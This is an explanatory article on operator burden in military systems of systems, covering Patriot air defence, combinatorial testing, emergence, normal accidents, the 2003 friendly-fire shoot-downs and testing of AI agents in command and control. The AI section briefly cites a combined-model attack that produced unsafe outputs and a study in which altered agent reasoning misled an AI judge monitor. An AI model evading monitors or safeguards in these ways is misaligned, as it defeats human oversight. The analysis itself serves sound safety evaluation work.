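# Military systems of systems and the burden on their operators

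## What a military system of systems is and what its operators do

A military system of systems is a set of systems that armed forces join to gain a capability that none of them has alone. Engineers call the parts constituent systems, and they may be radars, missile batteries, aircraft, command posts or software. Separate organisations build and manage them, and each is useful by itself. Air defence is the standard example. A radar on a hill, a missile battery in the next valley and a pair of fighters overhead can all work independently, but a link between them lets the battery's crew learn of an aircraft that their own radar cannot yet see. In 2008 the US Department of Defense's *Systems Engineering Guide for Systems of Systems* noted that a growing number of military capabilities depended on systems of systems.

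Linking a battery to other units also gives its crew new work. A mark on their screen may now come from another unit's radar and pass through another contractor's software, and the crew still has to decide whether it represents a bomber, a friendly aircraft or nothing. Operator burden is the attention, knowledge, judgement and coordination that a system demands of its users. The best-documented case is the US Army's Patriot air defence system, whose batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

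### Independence and authority

*Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (Maier, 1998) proposes two tests for identifying a system of systems. The first is operational independence, meaning that each component could still serve some purpose of its owner if the whole were taken apart. The second is managerial independence, meaning that the components actually are run independently. Separate organizations acquire them, and each component continues to operate in its own right after it joins the whole. Without these tests, the term could apply to nearly any machine, since most contain smaller machines. The paper gives the example of a desktop computer, whose disk drive and monitor are also systems.

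Systems engineers often attribute a longer list to Maier. It adds geographic distribution, evolutionary development (the whole is never quite finished, since owners keep changing and adding parts) and emergent behaviour, which arises from interactions between the parts and does not appear in any part alone. SEBoK's *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, an entry in the profession's online reference work, credits all five characteristics to the 1998 article, while *Agent Based Modeling the Emergent Behavior of a System of Systems* takes them from a 1996 paper. In 1998, however, Maier used only the two kinds of independence as tests. He argued against using distance as one because a warship can carry an entire integrated air defence system in a single hull.

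By these tests, an air defence network with no single acquisition or command authority is a system of systems, but an individual missile is not, because its motor, body and sensor do not operate independently. Maier also pointed out that independence costs money, because components that can work alone duplicate one another's abilities. A designer who wanted only the joint capability could build it more cheaply without the duplication. Armed forces have a good reason to keep it, because parts of an air defence network must keep working when the enemy destroys other parts, even if only one gunner with binoculars is left.

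The usual classification divides systems of systems into four forms according to who can give orders to the parts. In a directed system of systems, a central authority builds and runs the whole for a set purpose, and the components can work alone but normally work under that authority. An acknowledged one has recognised objectives, a designated manager and some resources, but each constituent system keeps its own owner, budget and development plan, so the manager has to negotiate changes. The US Ballistic Missile Defense System is an example. Members of a collaborative one agree on common purposes and cooperate more or less voluntarily. Maier's example is the internet, whose standards body has no power to enforce its standards. A virtual one, such as a national economy, has neither a central authority nor an agreed purpose. Maier's article included all of these except the acknowledged form,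 which came out of US defence work about ten years later.

Maier classed most air defence networks as directed because a military chain of command runs through them. But he expected central control to weaken wherever a network crosses from one armed service to another, and he warned that builders who mistake a collaborative system of systems for a directed one will overestimate their control. Operating procedures that secure cooperation within an army may not work between an army and an air force. A crew at a console may then have to rely on data from equipment that their own commander has no power to repair, upgrade or even inspect.

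### The claim for networks

Armed forces accept these difficulties because they expect large benefits. The best-known statement of that expectation is the theory of network-centric warfare. In *Network-Centric Warfare*, the Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation (2004) claims that "forces that are networked outfight forces that are not, everything else being equal", and it explains why in four steps. A robustly networked force shares information better. Sharing improves the quality of the information and gives units a common awareness of the situation. Common awareness lets them collaborate and "self-synchronise", that is, coordinate without waiting for detailed orders, and it speeds up command. All this "dramatically" increases the force's effectiveness.

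AFCEA, an association for military communications professionals, traced the four steps to a 2001 Defense Department report to Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Network Centric Operations* (2007) was more detached, attributing the view that shared awareness improves command and control to "proponents".

The argument's conclusion depends on every step, and only the first step is mainly about equipment. Radios and data standards can carry a message from one screen to another, but whether it helps the recipient understand the situation better depends on attention, training and time. The evidence on that point comes from studies of units that adopted such networks. Writing from an engineering perspective, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan argued in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that a network brings more sources, a greater volume of information,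 a faster pace and more uncertainty, all of which raise the mental demands on operators. Proponents set those demands aside when they qualify their argument with "everything else being equal."

### Patriot and its place in the network

The US Army fielded the Patriot air defense system in January 1984. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, described its layout in *Patriot Wars* (2017). The basic firing unit is the battery. It has a radar, missile launchers and an engagement control station, which is a van where a small crew runs the air battle. A battalion command post above the batteries coordinates several control stations. An Air Force controlling authority above the battalion gives permission to engage.

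An engagement passes through these elements in a fairly fixed order. The radar detects an object, and the software opens a track, a running record of the object's estimated position, motion and identity. The software also classifies the object, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. The crew add information from outside the radar, such as reports from the battalion, and apply the rules of engagement, which set what they may fire at and when. If the engagement goes ahead, a launcher fires a missile, which manoeuvres towards the target. The operator can still abort the missile in flight.

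By Maier's tests, a single Patriot battery hardly qualifies as a system of systems, because a launcher is of little use without a radar and a control station. The battery is better seen as a constituent system in a wider air defence network that also includes aircraft, other missile systems and the Air Force's command posts. Mares and Hawley (2018), in *Human Performance Challenges for the Future Force*, wrote more loosely of a "system of systems setting". That phrase fits the crew's position well enough, because they operate one constituent and much of what they must judge comes from the others.

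Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, defined four terms often used to describe Patriot. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for taking staffing, training and human limits into account when it develops equipment.) Patriot is joint because its command and control (the people, procedures and equipment through which commanders direct it) involves the Army, the Air Force and sometimes the Navy. It is network-centric because nobody can use it effectively without a robust network. It is complex because it has many interacting components, and knowledge-intensive because describing and understanding it takes a great deal of information.

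Here, as in Hawley's usage, "network-centric" means that a system needs data from other units and systems to operate normally. A plainer term for this dependence is "network-enabled." The Office of Force Transformation, in its brochure, used "network-centric" to promise an advantage, but a weapon can be network-enabled without its crew being any better informed than their predecessors.

Hawley used the four descriptors to argue that Patriot, though an old system, resembled the weapons the Army was about to buy more than those it already had, and so offered an early look at the human problems the new weapons would bring. The comparison has some merit, but the descriptors are broad enough to fit almost any modern command network, so sharing them is weak evidence that two systems are alike. Patriot's history can show that a certain kind of trouble is possible and how it comes about, but not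 how common it is in other systems.

Hawley uses "complexity" to mean technical complexity, which is the number and variety of interacting parts, modes, software versions and links in the equipment. Tactical complexity is the variety and ambiguity of the threats, friendly forces, rules and authorities that an operator has to deal with. Patriot's designers first meant it for use against aircraft. Since the Gulf War of 1991 the Army has used it mainly against ballistic missiles, and by 2007 planners expected it to face cruise missiles and drones as well. Hawley noted that this widening range of threats had made the command problem considerably harder.

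Patriot has an automatic mode, and an engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that its logic for controlling engagements came from Safeguard, an American anti-ballistic-missile system that the Army briefly deployed in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where commanders would tolerate a very high risk of error. Patriot works much lower down, in a cluttered and ambiguous sky, where it is considerably more likely to misclassify a track. The engagement logic was a reasonable choice for Safeguard but became hazardous in Patriot because the tactical situation was different.

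### From doing the task to supervising it

Under manual control, people perform most or all of a task themselves, as when an anti-aircraft gunner finds an aircraft through binoculars, aims and fires. Under supervisory control, a machine runs the process while a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes. Cummings and her co-authors described the supervisor as someone who intermittently gives a computer commands and receives feedback from it, while the computer observes and acts on the world through its own sensors and actuators. The supervisor therefore sees the sky as the computer represents it, including any tracks the computer has mislabeled.

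Patriot's two operating modes fall at different points between these extremes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer helps a good deal, but the system will not fire until an operator authorises it. Cummings and colleagues called this management by consent. In automatic mode, which they called management by exception, the system fires unless an operator stops it. They put the time for a veto at about 15 seconds. Hawley complained that the automatic mode is nearly all or nothing, with few points at which a crew can influence one step of the engagement and leave the rest to the machine.

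The Army's original guidance was for Patriot crews to engage aircraft in semi-automatic mode. Hawley judges that this mode does not work against ballistic missiles because the engagement is too intricate and too short for a person to take part in each step. As the Army added automation to cope with faster threats, the crew's role gradually shifted from operating the system towards supervising it. *Not by widgets alone*, an article in Armed Forces Journal, named the loss of effective control as the main human shortfall that investigators found in Patriot.

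Automation seldom takes over a whole job. Residual functions are the tasks left to people because the machine cannot do them reliably. For example, an aircraft's identification equipment may have failed while its path resembles an attacker's. Hawley called software written for clearer cases "brittle", meaning that it handles unusual or ambiguous situations badly. The crew must then judge the aircraft themselves, if they have the time and expertise. Residual functions are therefore likely to be the hardest part of the job. Yet Hawley found that Patriot's designers and testers had paid little explicit attention to what these functions were or whether operators could reasonably perform them. They also had not worked out how to train people for them, or how reliable the crew and equipment would be together.

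To perform a residual function well, an operator needs situation awareness, which means perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and anticipating what happens next. For example, an operator might perceive a new track, understand that it is a friendly aircraft on its way home and anticipate that it will cross the battery's sector in two minutes. Situation awareness is easier to define than to measure. Cummings and colleagues reported that researchers dispute how closely it is related to performance. Questioning operators in the middle of a task may disrupt it, and operators' ratings of their own awareness reflect how they make judgements more than how aware they are. This is a problem for the network-centric claim, because its two middle links are about awareness.

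Automation bias is relying on what an automated system reports or recommends more than its past performance justifies. A crew member shows this bias by approving a launch against a track labeled "ballistic missile" when the displayed speed and height fit an aircraft better. Some reliance is necessary, because nobody in a control station can recompute a radar track by hand, and a supervisor who doubted every label would be useless. Operators can avoid the bias only if they know how the system has performed. Hawley found that operational tests of Patriot had revealed problems with track classification, but that this information did not reach operator training.

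### Four parts of the burden

Operator burden in a system of systems has four parts. Operators judge faults by deciding whether the equipment is showing them something real. They have to know the system, including its modes, its weak points and the meaning of data from other units. They handle messages, displays and voice calls, and pass on what others need. They also supervise automated processes and choose when to step in.

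Other divisions are possible. Cummings and colleagues listed ten challenges for supervisors in networked operations, including information overload, team coordination, the allocation of attention, trust and accountability, and they conceded that the ten overlap. The four parts also overlap, as one of their examples shows. When Patriot batteries stand close together, their radars can produce false targets on a crew's screen. A crew member must already know that neighbouring batteries cause this effect to suspect that a target is false. To check, he may need to call the battalion or look for another radar's report, and if the system is in automatic mode he must do so while supervising a process that ends in a launch. The false target is a result of technical complexity, but the danger of a mistake depends on tactical complexity, since a real track in the same place might be a missile or a friendly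 aircraft. Cummings and colleagues judged 15 seconds too short to sort out false targets and also establish, through any other channel, whether a track was friend or foe.

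## Why the behaviour of the whole is hard to predict and test

An engineer who tested one Patriot radar alone would never find the false targets that neighbouring batteries can cause. Testers can look for such interactions by running the parts together, but there are a great many combinations. The owners also keep changing the parts, and the links between them form and break. It may even be impossible to predict some behaviour from descriptions of the parts.

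### Counting the combinations

Suppose a network joins 12 systems, any two of which can interact. There are 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 such pairs. Now suppose that three versions of each system's software are in service, because units upgrade at different times. The network then has 3^12 = 531,441 possible version combinations, and testing them all at one a day would take about 1,455 years. A thirteenth system would add 12 pairs and triple the version combinations to about 1.6 million.

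Software testers can reduce the number of tests through pairwise testing, in which every version of each system runs with every version of every other system at least once. Twelve systems with three versions each form 66 pairs, and each pair has nine version combinations, making 594 in all. One test of the whole network covers 66 of these, one for each pair, so at least nine tests are necessary. The actual minimum is 15, and *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019) gives the same figure for any number of factors from 11 to 20 with three values each. A network could therefore grow from 11 systems to 20 without needing another pairwise test, while its version combinations rose from 177,147 to almost 3.5 billion.

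The tables behind these figures are covering arrays, in which each row is a test and each column is something that varies. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a program with four two-way settings, which has 16 possible configurations but needs only five tests to cover every pair of settings. Larger arrays can cover every combination of values in three or more columns. According to a NIST page last updated in 2008, empirical studies found that covering combinations of up to six columns is enough to find all the errors in most software packages. Six-way coverage of the 12 systems would take at least 3^6 = 729 tests, and probably many more. That is too many for live exercises but feasible in simulation, so the half-million combinations are a weaker reason for pessimism than they first appear.

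Pairwise testing still leaves many three-way combinations untested. Any three systems have 27 version combinations, and 15 tests can include at most 15 of them. Across the whole network, 15 tests can cover at most 3,300 of the 5,940 three-way combinations. They could easily miss a fault that appears only when particular versions of the radar, command post and radio are used together.

A test with the right pair of versions can still miss a fault that depends on timing. If two programs each carry out ten steps in a fixed order, their steps can interleave in 184,756 ways. The test runs through one of those orders, and the fault may occur in another.

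Crew behaviour is harder still to put in a table. Each column needs a short list of values, such as "day shift" and "night shift". But a crew may have stopped paying attention to an alarm that sounds too often, or agreed a shortcut over the radio with the next battery, and testers cannot list habits that nobody has written down. How a crew prepares for a test also affects the result. NIST's limit of six came from experience with software packages, and it may not hold for a network that includes people.

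### Owners who upgrade separately

A covering array is designed for a list of systems and versions that stays fixed while the tests run. *Engineering Complex Systems*, by Norman and Kuras of the non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes a case where the list changed, the US Air Force's Air and Space Operations Center. The Center provided the tools for planning and monitoring air operations in Afghanistan and Iraq. It consisted of more than 80 elements, including applications, servers, databases and communications equipment, which made more than 3,160 pairs.

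The elements' lack of common management and shared design concepts caused more trouble than their number. Most had other customers, and they changed at different rates in response to different pressures. The programme office responsible for the centre wanted an overall design, but it did not pay for many of the component systems and could not make their owners follow one. Norman and Kuras called the result "an opportunistic aggregation, not a design". Managers of acknowledged systems of systems are usually in the same position as this programme office.

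When a system has one owner, engineers can use version control to check that all changes fit together before release. Kopetz (2013), in *System-of-Systems Complexity*, pointed out that the separate owners of constituent systems generally cannot coordinate in this way. Each owner changes its system when its own organisation needs the change, with little thought for the effect on the whole. Testers therefore have no fixed, authoritative specification to test against, and a network that behaves correctly now may later stop doing so.

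A change to one system may not visibly break anything. Suppose a radar's owner lowers the confidence required for its software to label a track "hostile". The message format stays the same and every interface test still passes, but the command post now receives more hostile labels, and each label indicates slightly less certainty. Kopetz noted that when two organisations share an interface, each usually has its own specification of what the messages mean. A standard message format can hide the difference between these specifications.

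Norman and Kuras observed that the large tests meant to catch such problems become harder to carry out as the system grows. Organisations have limited staff, time and money for them, and the plans for covering everything become unwieldy. A large test is also more likely to reveal an incompatibility, and it is then often unclear what to do about it. They wanted engineers to find these problems before the final system test, and especially before operational testing. Their argument rests on their experience with one programme rather than on measurements. The centre also did its job in two wars, so their evidence shows that such a system is hard to build and modify, not that it will fail in use.

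### Links that drop and return

Radio links fail in war when units move behind hills, the enemy jams the signal or a relay is destroyed. If the 12 systems share one network and each may be connected or cut off, there are 2^12 = 4,096 patterns of connection. Since each system may also run any of the three software versions, there are about 2.2 billion states in total. Testers could deal with much of this by adding columns to the covering array. It would be harder to test what each system does while it is cut off, because it keeps working and updating its own records.

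If two batteries share a track of an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second and the link between them fails for 40 seconds, the aircraft covers 10 kilometres and may turn before the link returns. Meanwhile, the battery that relied on the other's radar projects the old track forward. When the link returns, its software has to determine whether the incoming and projected tracks belong to the same aircraft. It may wrongly keep them separate, so that one aircraft appears as two, or merge the projected track with that of a different aircraft nearby, so that two appear as one.

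The result depends on how long the outage lasted, what the aircraft did, the order in which delayed messages arrived and whether the two systems' clocks agreed. A test could go perfectly with the link either up or down throughout, because the trouble arises when the link changes from one state to the other.

Kopetz recommended that engineers specify the timing of messages as well as their format and meaning. Kopetz also recommended that all the constituent systems share a time base, so that each can put events in the right order, and that they detect failures quickly and recover within a stated time. These measures are sensible, but separate owners have to agree to them. Even with them in place, software can calculate from a timestamp that a report is 40 seconds old but must still estimate where the aircraft has gone since.

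### Two kinds of emergence

Engineers often call surprises like these emergent. The word covers two rather different situations, and it helps to keep them apart.

Kopetz's example of an emergent property is deadlock. One program holds a file and waits for a radio channel, while another holds the channel and waits for the file, so neither can continue. Neither program is faulty on its own. An engineer with both programs' rules could have predicted the deadlock by comparing them, so it was unforeseen only because nobody had worked it out. Kopetz also allowed for emergent properties that designers expect and want.

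Cavalcante, Batista and Oquendo (2024), in *Looking back and forward*, took the stronger view that emergent behaviour is unexpected by definition. They imagined drones, owned by several city councils, that gather to monitor a flood. Each drone responds only to its neighbours, but together they form a flock, split up and join again. In their account, someone who knew how every individual drone behaves could still not deduce the flocking.

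In 1987 the computer scientist Craig Reynolds simulated lifelike flocks by giving each bird three rules: avoid collisions, match your neighbours' velocity and stay near them. Studying one bird would not have been enough to produce a flock, but simulating many birds that followed these rules was. Flocking is therefore an awkward example for the claim that the behaviour of a whole cannot be derived from its parts and their interactions. The philosopher Mark Bedau later called this weak emergence, meaning behaviour that follows from the parts and their interactions but that people can discover only by simulating them step by step.

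Some behaviour of a military network cannot be deduced in advance even with a simulation, because some of the inputs do not exist yet. The next software version is unwritten, the enemy has not chosen his tactics and the crew has not yet improvised a way round a failed radio. Other inputs exist but are inaccessible in a contractor's files. A practical test of whether behaviour was unpredictable or merely unforeseen is whether engineers could have derived it with plenty of computing time and all the information available before the event. False targets between neighbouring radars would probably count as merely unforeseen, since the designers knew how the radars worked.

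If the behaviour could have been deduced in advance, the owners should pool their specifications and simulate more. If it could not, more analysis beforehand would have been wasted, and money is better spent on detecting trouble early and keeping it from spreading. The distinction also affects blame, because a contractor who calls a fault emergent implies that no one could have prevented it, which is untrue of faults such as deadlocks.

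### Normal accidents and loose coupling

The best-known theory of accidents in complex technology came from the American sociologist Charles Perrow. His 1984 book *Normal Accidents* compared technologies on two properties, interactive complexity and coupling. Interactive complexity is high when parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Coupling is tight when a process has little slack, so that steps follow each other fast in a fixed order and nobody can pause the process or substitute something else.

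Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, small failures will eventually combine faster than the operators can understand them. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open while an indicator light suggested it was shut. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators believed the reactor system had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system is built, though he thought they might be rare.

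Perrow's theory requires a system to be both complex and tightly coupled. A university is complex, but if two departments book the same hall, there are days to sort it out. A dam is tightly coupled, but when it fails, everyone understands what is happening. Perrow also saw a dilemma for managers of systems with both properties. Complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires central control and rehearsed responses, and it is hard to have both. An air defence crew faces a similar dilemma when it doubts a track but must follow an engagement procedure that takes seconds.

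One weakness of the theory is that Perrow placed industries on his two scales, complexity and coupling, by judgement. Without a way to measure either, it is easy to decide after an accident that a system must have been high in both. The theory also gives no accident rate, so a commander cannot use it to judge whether to expect an accident once a year or once a century.

Another objection, from engineers, is that designers can choose how tightly the systems are coupled. In Kopetz's approach, for example, constituent systems exchange messages only through a few stable, fully specified interfaces, and each owner is free to change whatever lies behind them. Each system is also a fault-containment unit, so its failures stay inside it and other systems detect them quickly. Complexity inside one system then matters less to its neighbours. Many of the 66 possible pairs in the 12-system network would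 interact only in narrow, predictable ways. Batteries that can fight alone, as Maier described, loosen the coupling further.

The objection holds for some parts of an air defence network but not for others. Over hours, the network is loosely coupled, because another battery can take over a sector and crews can revert to voice radio. During an engagement in automatic mode, it is tightly coupled. Cummings and her colleagues put the time available for a veto at about 15 seconds, and stable interfaces do not lengthen it. Norman and Kuras added that the software joining existing systems tends to follow one particular way of working, and so binds them into rigid relationships. Integration can therefore tighten the coupling between parts that were loosely coupled before.

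### What AI agents change

All of this applies to networks of conventional software. An AI agent makes testing harder because it chooses its own sources and tools as it pursues a goal over several steps, so some of its connections are not fixed until it is running.

The US military has begun to put agents into command systems. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has rebranded as the Department of War, announced a project called Agent Network on 25 June 2026, according to the government technology news outlet MeriTalk. According to the official release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. The Department stated that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain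 in charge of every decision. It also promised rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight throughout development and fielding, but did not describe the tests.

Two months later, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined what could support such a promise in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly from US, British and NATO bodies, and asked what each practice assumes about the system being tested. They found eight assumptions, which they grouped into four clusters, and argued that AI agents weaken all eight.

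| Cluster | What established methods assume | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can divide possible behaviour into classes and sample each | It builds new sequences of actions as it goes |
| Specifiability | Testers can specify the inputs in advance | It chooses which sources to query |
| Specifiability | The set of connected tools and platforms is fixed | It can gain tools and subagents after certification |
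| Stability | Repeated trials sample the same stable process | Early variations carry forward into later steps |
| Stability | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Its memory changes while the software version does not |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | It may reorder its priorities as events unfold |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents feed each other outputs that no tester supplied |
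| Supervisability | An operator can understand the system and intervene in time | Its speed, opacity and delegation make both harder |

Testers who divide behaviour into classes can miss a dangerous case. In one scenario, an agent that allocates forces proposes two moves. The first shifts a maintenance unit from one support area to another. The second removes the unit screening the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Both moves reassign a unit, so a tester might put them in the same class and check only the harmless one.

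The version arithmetic also assumes that changes are declared. In the 12-system example, each system had three versions, and anyone could look up which one was installed. An agent with a persistent memory may behave differently after every watch while its version number stays the same. In another scenario, an agent maintains a shared picture of shipping and passes it from one watch to the next. The picture mixes the agent's past inferences with actual observations, and the new officer cannot tell which is which. Nothing in current practice would prompt a new test, because no change has been declared.

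Composability is closest to the older problem of emergence. Engineers normally test the parts first and then focus on the interfaces between them, which they can do because the interfaces are documented. The interface between agents is often ordinary language that one agent writes during operation and another interprets, so the receiving agent may get inputs quite unlike those it was tested on.

Parts that are each valid can still conflict. In a planning scenario from Richard and colleagues, one agent plans supplies, another plans strikes and a third plans intelligence collection, and a coordinating agent combines the results. Each plan is sound by itself, but the three may be based on different positions and timetables for the same force. The supply plan might have a brigade reach a river on Tuesday, while the strike plan has it there on Wednesday. Testing each agent separately would not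 reveal the error, because it arises only when the plans are combined. Human staffs used to catch such mismatches by talking to each other, but the coordinating agent has replaced those conversations.

There is little evidence that this happens in military systems. Richard and colleagues acknowledged that they inferred the strain on testing methods from the properties of agents and ran no tests. In the most striking experiment they cited, by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, a malicious user obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone. The experiment involved a deliberate attack and no command system, but it shows that two parts that do well in individual tests can still be unsafe in combination.

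Richard and colleagues are less convincing when they claim in the review that each additional agent exponentially increases the number of tests required. This is true of exhaustive testing, but the covering-array figures show that the number of pairwise tests grows far more slowly. They make a better point in a footnote, that small test sets rely on most faults involving only a few factors at a time, which nobody has validated for groups of agents. Even the list of factors is uncertain when an agent can add a new tool after testing ends.

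### Smaller claims and one left open

Richard and colleagues asked what testers could reasonably hope to show about an agent. They used the idea of an assurance case, which consists of a claim, evidence and an argument connecting the two. A test may produce good evidence about the agent in the laboratory, while the argument that it will behave the same way in the field is weak. The researchers therefore replaced broad claims about the whole system with ten narrower ones.

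Three of the ten claims concern specifying what the agent may do. Testers would show that the agent is fit for a limited role in stated conditions, that they can recognise an unsafe plan even when the final answer looks acceptable, and that software checks high-consequence actions against explicit rules before the agent takes them. Three more claims concern stability. Testers would show that they can distinguish a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation between runs, trace its cause, and get a correction to everything that depends on the faulty information. The remaining four claims apply to groups of agents. They require testers to establish confidence again once the group is assembled, observe what passes between the agents, trace failures to their origin, and detect emergent capabilities or goals.

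Showing that a system is safe in a limited role is more achievable than showing that it is safe in general, but the methods are immature. The idea of a limited role comes from self-driving cars, whose makers state the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself. Such a list is harder to write for a battlefield because an enemy is trying to change the conditions. Another method uses an AI model to judge the record of an agent's steps. In one study cited in the review, changing the agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions alone raised the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. Many of the other methods come from preprints, and nobody has validated them under command-and-control conditions.

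Some of the evidence can come only once a system is in service. Richard and colleagues therefore proposed that test results should expire under set conditions, and that someone should be responsible for any remaining uncertainty. Adding an agent to a group would reopen the assessment of the whole group. This makes the decision to field a system a continuing one, which suits a network whose parts change anyway. It also means more work for test organisations, which Norman and Kuras described as already having too few people for large tests.

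None of the ten claims covers supervisability, which is whether an operator can really control the system. Richard and colleagues identified it as one of their four clusters but did not assess it, giving two reasons. Supervisability is a property of the operator and the system together, so evidence about it has to come from studies with human subjects, which their collection of testing practices did not include. It also depends on the stability results, because nobody can tell whether an operator trusts an agent too much without first knowing how reliably the agent performs.

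Those are fair reasons for limiting a paper, but the gap concerns human supervision, and the Department of War's reassurance about Agent Network rests on a commander remaining in charge of every decision. Richard and colleagues regarded supervisability as the largest gap in the research. They also showed that an obvious measure, the rate at which operators approve an agent's recommendations, would not fill it, because the rate rises both when the recommendations improve and when operators stop reading them. To tell the two apart, testers would need to record which recommendations operators reject and why.

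## How a fault in one system becomes another operator's decision

An operator who approves or rejects a recommendation relies on tracks, many of which come from someone else's equipment. An air defence network builds its picture of one aircraft in about eight steps. A fault at any step can reach a crew who had no part in causing it and may have only seconds to notice it.

### From an echo to a decision

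Suppose a friendly jet is flying home at night from a strike, and the crew of a battery near the coast has to decide whether to shoot at it. Details vary between networks, and the numbers here are invented.

The chain starts with detection. A radar sends out pulses, and its software counts an echo as a detection if it is stronger than a set threshold. Lowering the threshold picks up weaker targets but also lets in more noise. If the radar checks a million small patches of sky on each sweep, and noise crosses the threshold in one patch in a million, there will be one false detection per sweep on average. The radar's own crew may be able to examine the raw signal, but a crew who receive only the finished track over a link usually cannot, and they have no sign of an aircraft the radar missed.

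The software opens a track only after more than one detection. It might require three out of five sweeps to show a detection roughly where a moving object should be. If noise produced a detection there on 1 per cent of sweeps, it would meet that requirement by chance about once in 100,000 tries. This protection works only if the noise is random. Interference from a neighbouring radar may return on every sweep, and the software then opens a track where there is no object. The false track has a speed, a height and a heading, just as a real one does.

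Software can also lose track of a real aircraft. If a jet turns hard, its next echo may fall outside the area the software predicted. The software then drops the track and opens another when the radar picks up the jet again. The new track has a different number, and the "friend" label on the old one may not carry over. On the battery's screen, one symbol disappears and an unlabelled one appears nearby.

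Meanwhile a second radar is tracking the same jet, and software at the command post has to match the two tracks. If the second radar points one degree off true, it will place a jet 100 kilometres away about 1.7 kilometres from its real position. Software that matches only tracks within one kilometre of each other will then show two aircraft. The crew cannot tell this duplicate from a real pair flying together unless they know about the alignment error. A wider matching distance would remove the duplicate but make the software more likely to merge two real aircraft into one. Even a correct match has a side effect, because the network retires one of the two track numbers.

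Military aircraft identify themselves with a transponder, a radio that answers coded queries from IFF (identification friend or foe) equipment. A valid reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because the transponder may be broken or set to the wrong code, or the equipment that sent the query may be faulty. All of these problems can produce the same "unknown" on the battery's screen. The equipment may also attach one aircraft's reply to another aircraft's track.

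To classify an object, the software compares its track's speed, height and path with stored descriptions of aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. A fast jet descending towards a radar can resemble an anti-radiation missile. The crew can normally see the label, the speed and the height, but not how close the software came to choosing a different label.

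The command post then distributes the track over a data link. If the link drops and the battery's software projects the old track forward, the crew may not notice, because a 30-second-old track can look the same as a one-second-old track unless the display marks its age.

Correct data may still not reach the person who needs it, because no screen can show everything the computer holds. A jet's altitude may be in a table on one console while the commander is looking at a map on another.

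The crew now have a symbol and a label, and very little time to check them. They can query the transponder again, check whether the height is rising or falling, or call the battalion. These checks are fairly good at exposing a wrong identity or a stale track. They are less useful against a false track, because neither a false track nor an enemy missile would answer the query.

### Few missiles and many friendly aircraft

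Suppose the network handles 5,000 friendly tracks and 10 enemy missiles over a campaign. Its software recognises 99 per cent of the missiles and mistakes only 0.1 per cent of the friendly tracks for missiles. On average, it will raise 9.9 true alarms (10 × 0.99) and 5 false ones (5,000 × 0.001). About one alarm in three is false, even though the software misidentifies so few friendly tracks.

The proportion of false alarms depends heavily on how many missiles the enemy fires. If there were 100 missiles, about one alarm in 21 would be false, but if there were one missile, five in six would be. To judge how far to trust an alarm, a crew therefore need to know both the software's accuracy and roughly what is in the sky, which may change from day to day.

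Now suppose that ten batteries judge every friendly track and that their errors are independent. The chance that all ten judge a given track correctly is 0.999^10, or about 99 per cent, so about 50 of the 5,000 tracks will be misjudged by at least one battery. If any battery may fire on its own judgement, 50 friendly aircraft are in danger instead of 5.

Checking one battery against another is also very useful when their errors are independent. If two batteries must agree before either fires, the expected number of false alarms drops to 0.005 (5,000 × 0.001 × 0.001), and the pair will still recognise 9.8 of the 10 missiles on average.

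If all ten batteries receive the same track and run the same software, they will misjudge the same 5 aircraft. This endangers fewer aircraft than independent errors would, but a second battery cannot catch the first one's mistakes because it will make them too. Even if the batteries share only some data and the second repeats half of the first one's mistakes, 2.5 false alarms will survive the check, 500 times as many as with independent batteries.

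Some engineers want networks to be uniform in this way. In *Complex Systems Engineering Applications for Future BMC2* (battle management, command and control), Young proposed that every unit run common software on shared data, so that the same inputs would give them all the same picture, assessment and decision. The units could then pick the best-placed weapon for each target and avoid wasting missiles by firing at the same one. The numbers partly support her proposal, since misjudging 5 aircraft is better than misjudging 50.

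Young recognised that false data, lost communications and delays could disrupt such a network. Her remedies included spare links and a copy of the processor in every unit. The copies help if one breaks down, but they do not protect against a false track, because each will process it in the same way. Young also argued that every unit would gain a complete understanding of the whole system, but it is safer to say that each would have a complete copy of the shared picture, including its errors.

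Agreement between units is good evidence only if their sources differ. When four units report the same track, a crew may not be able to tell whether four radars detected the object or only one did and the other three units relayed its report.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the main combat phase of the invasion of Iraq. Hawley reported in 2007 that nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles. The other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

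Friendly aircraft thus accounted for 18 per cent of the engagements, a rate that the Army found unacceptable. The figure is imprecise because there were so few engagements. If they are treated as a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 per cent. The figure also does not mean that Patriot misjudged 18 per cent of the friendly aircraft it tracked. That share can be far smaller, as in the invented example, where a third of the alarms were false although the software was wrong about only one friendly track in 1,000.

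Patriot shot down the Tornado first, after its software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a threat to the battery itself. The rules at the time allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. The crew's organisation discouraged them from doubting such classifications. Hawley described its culture as one of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

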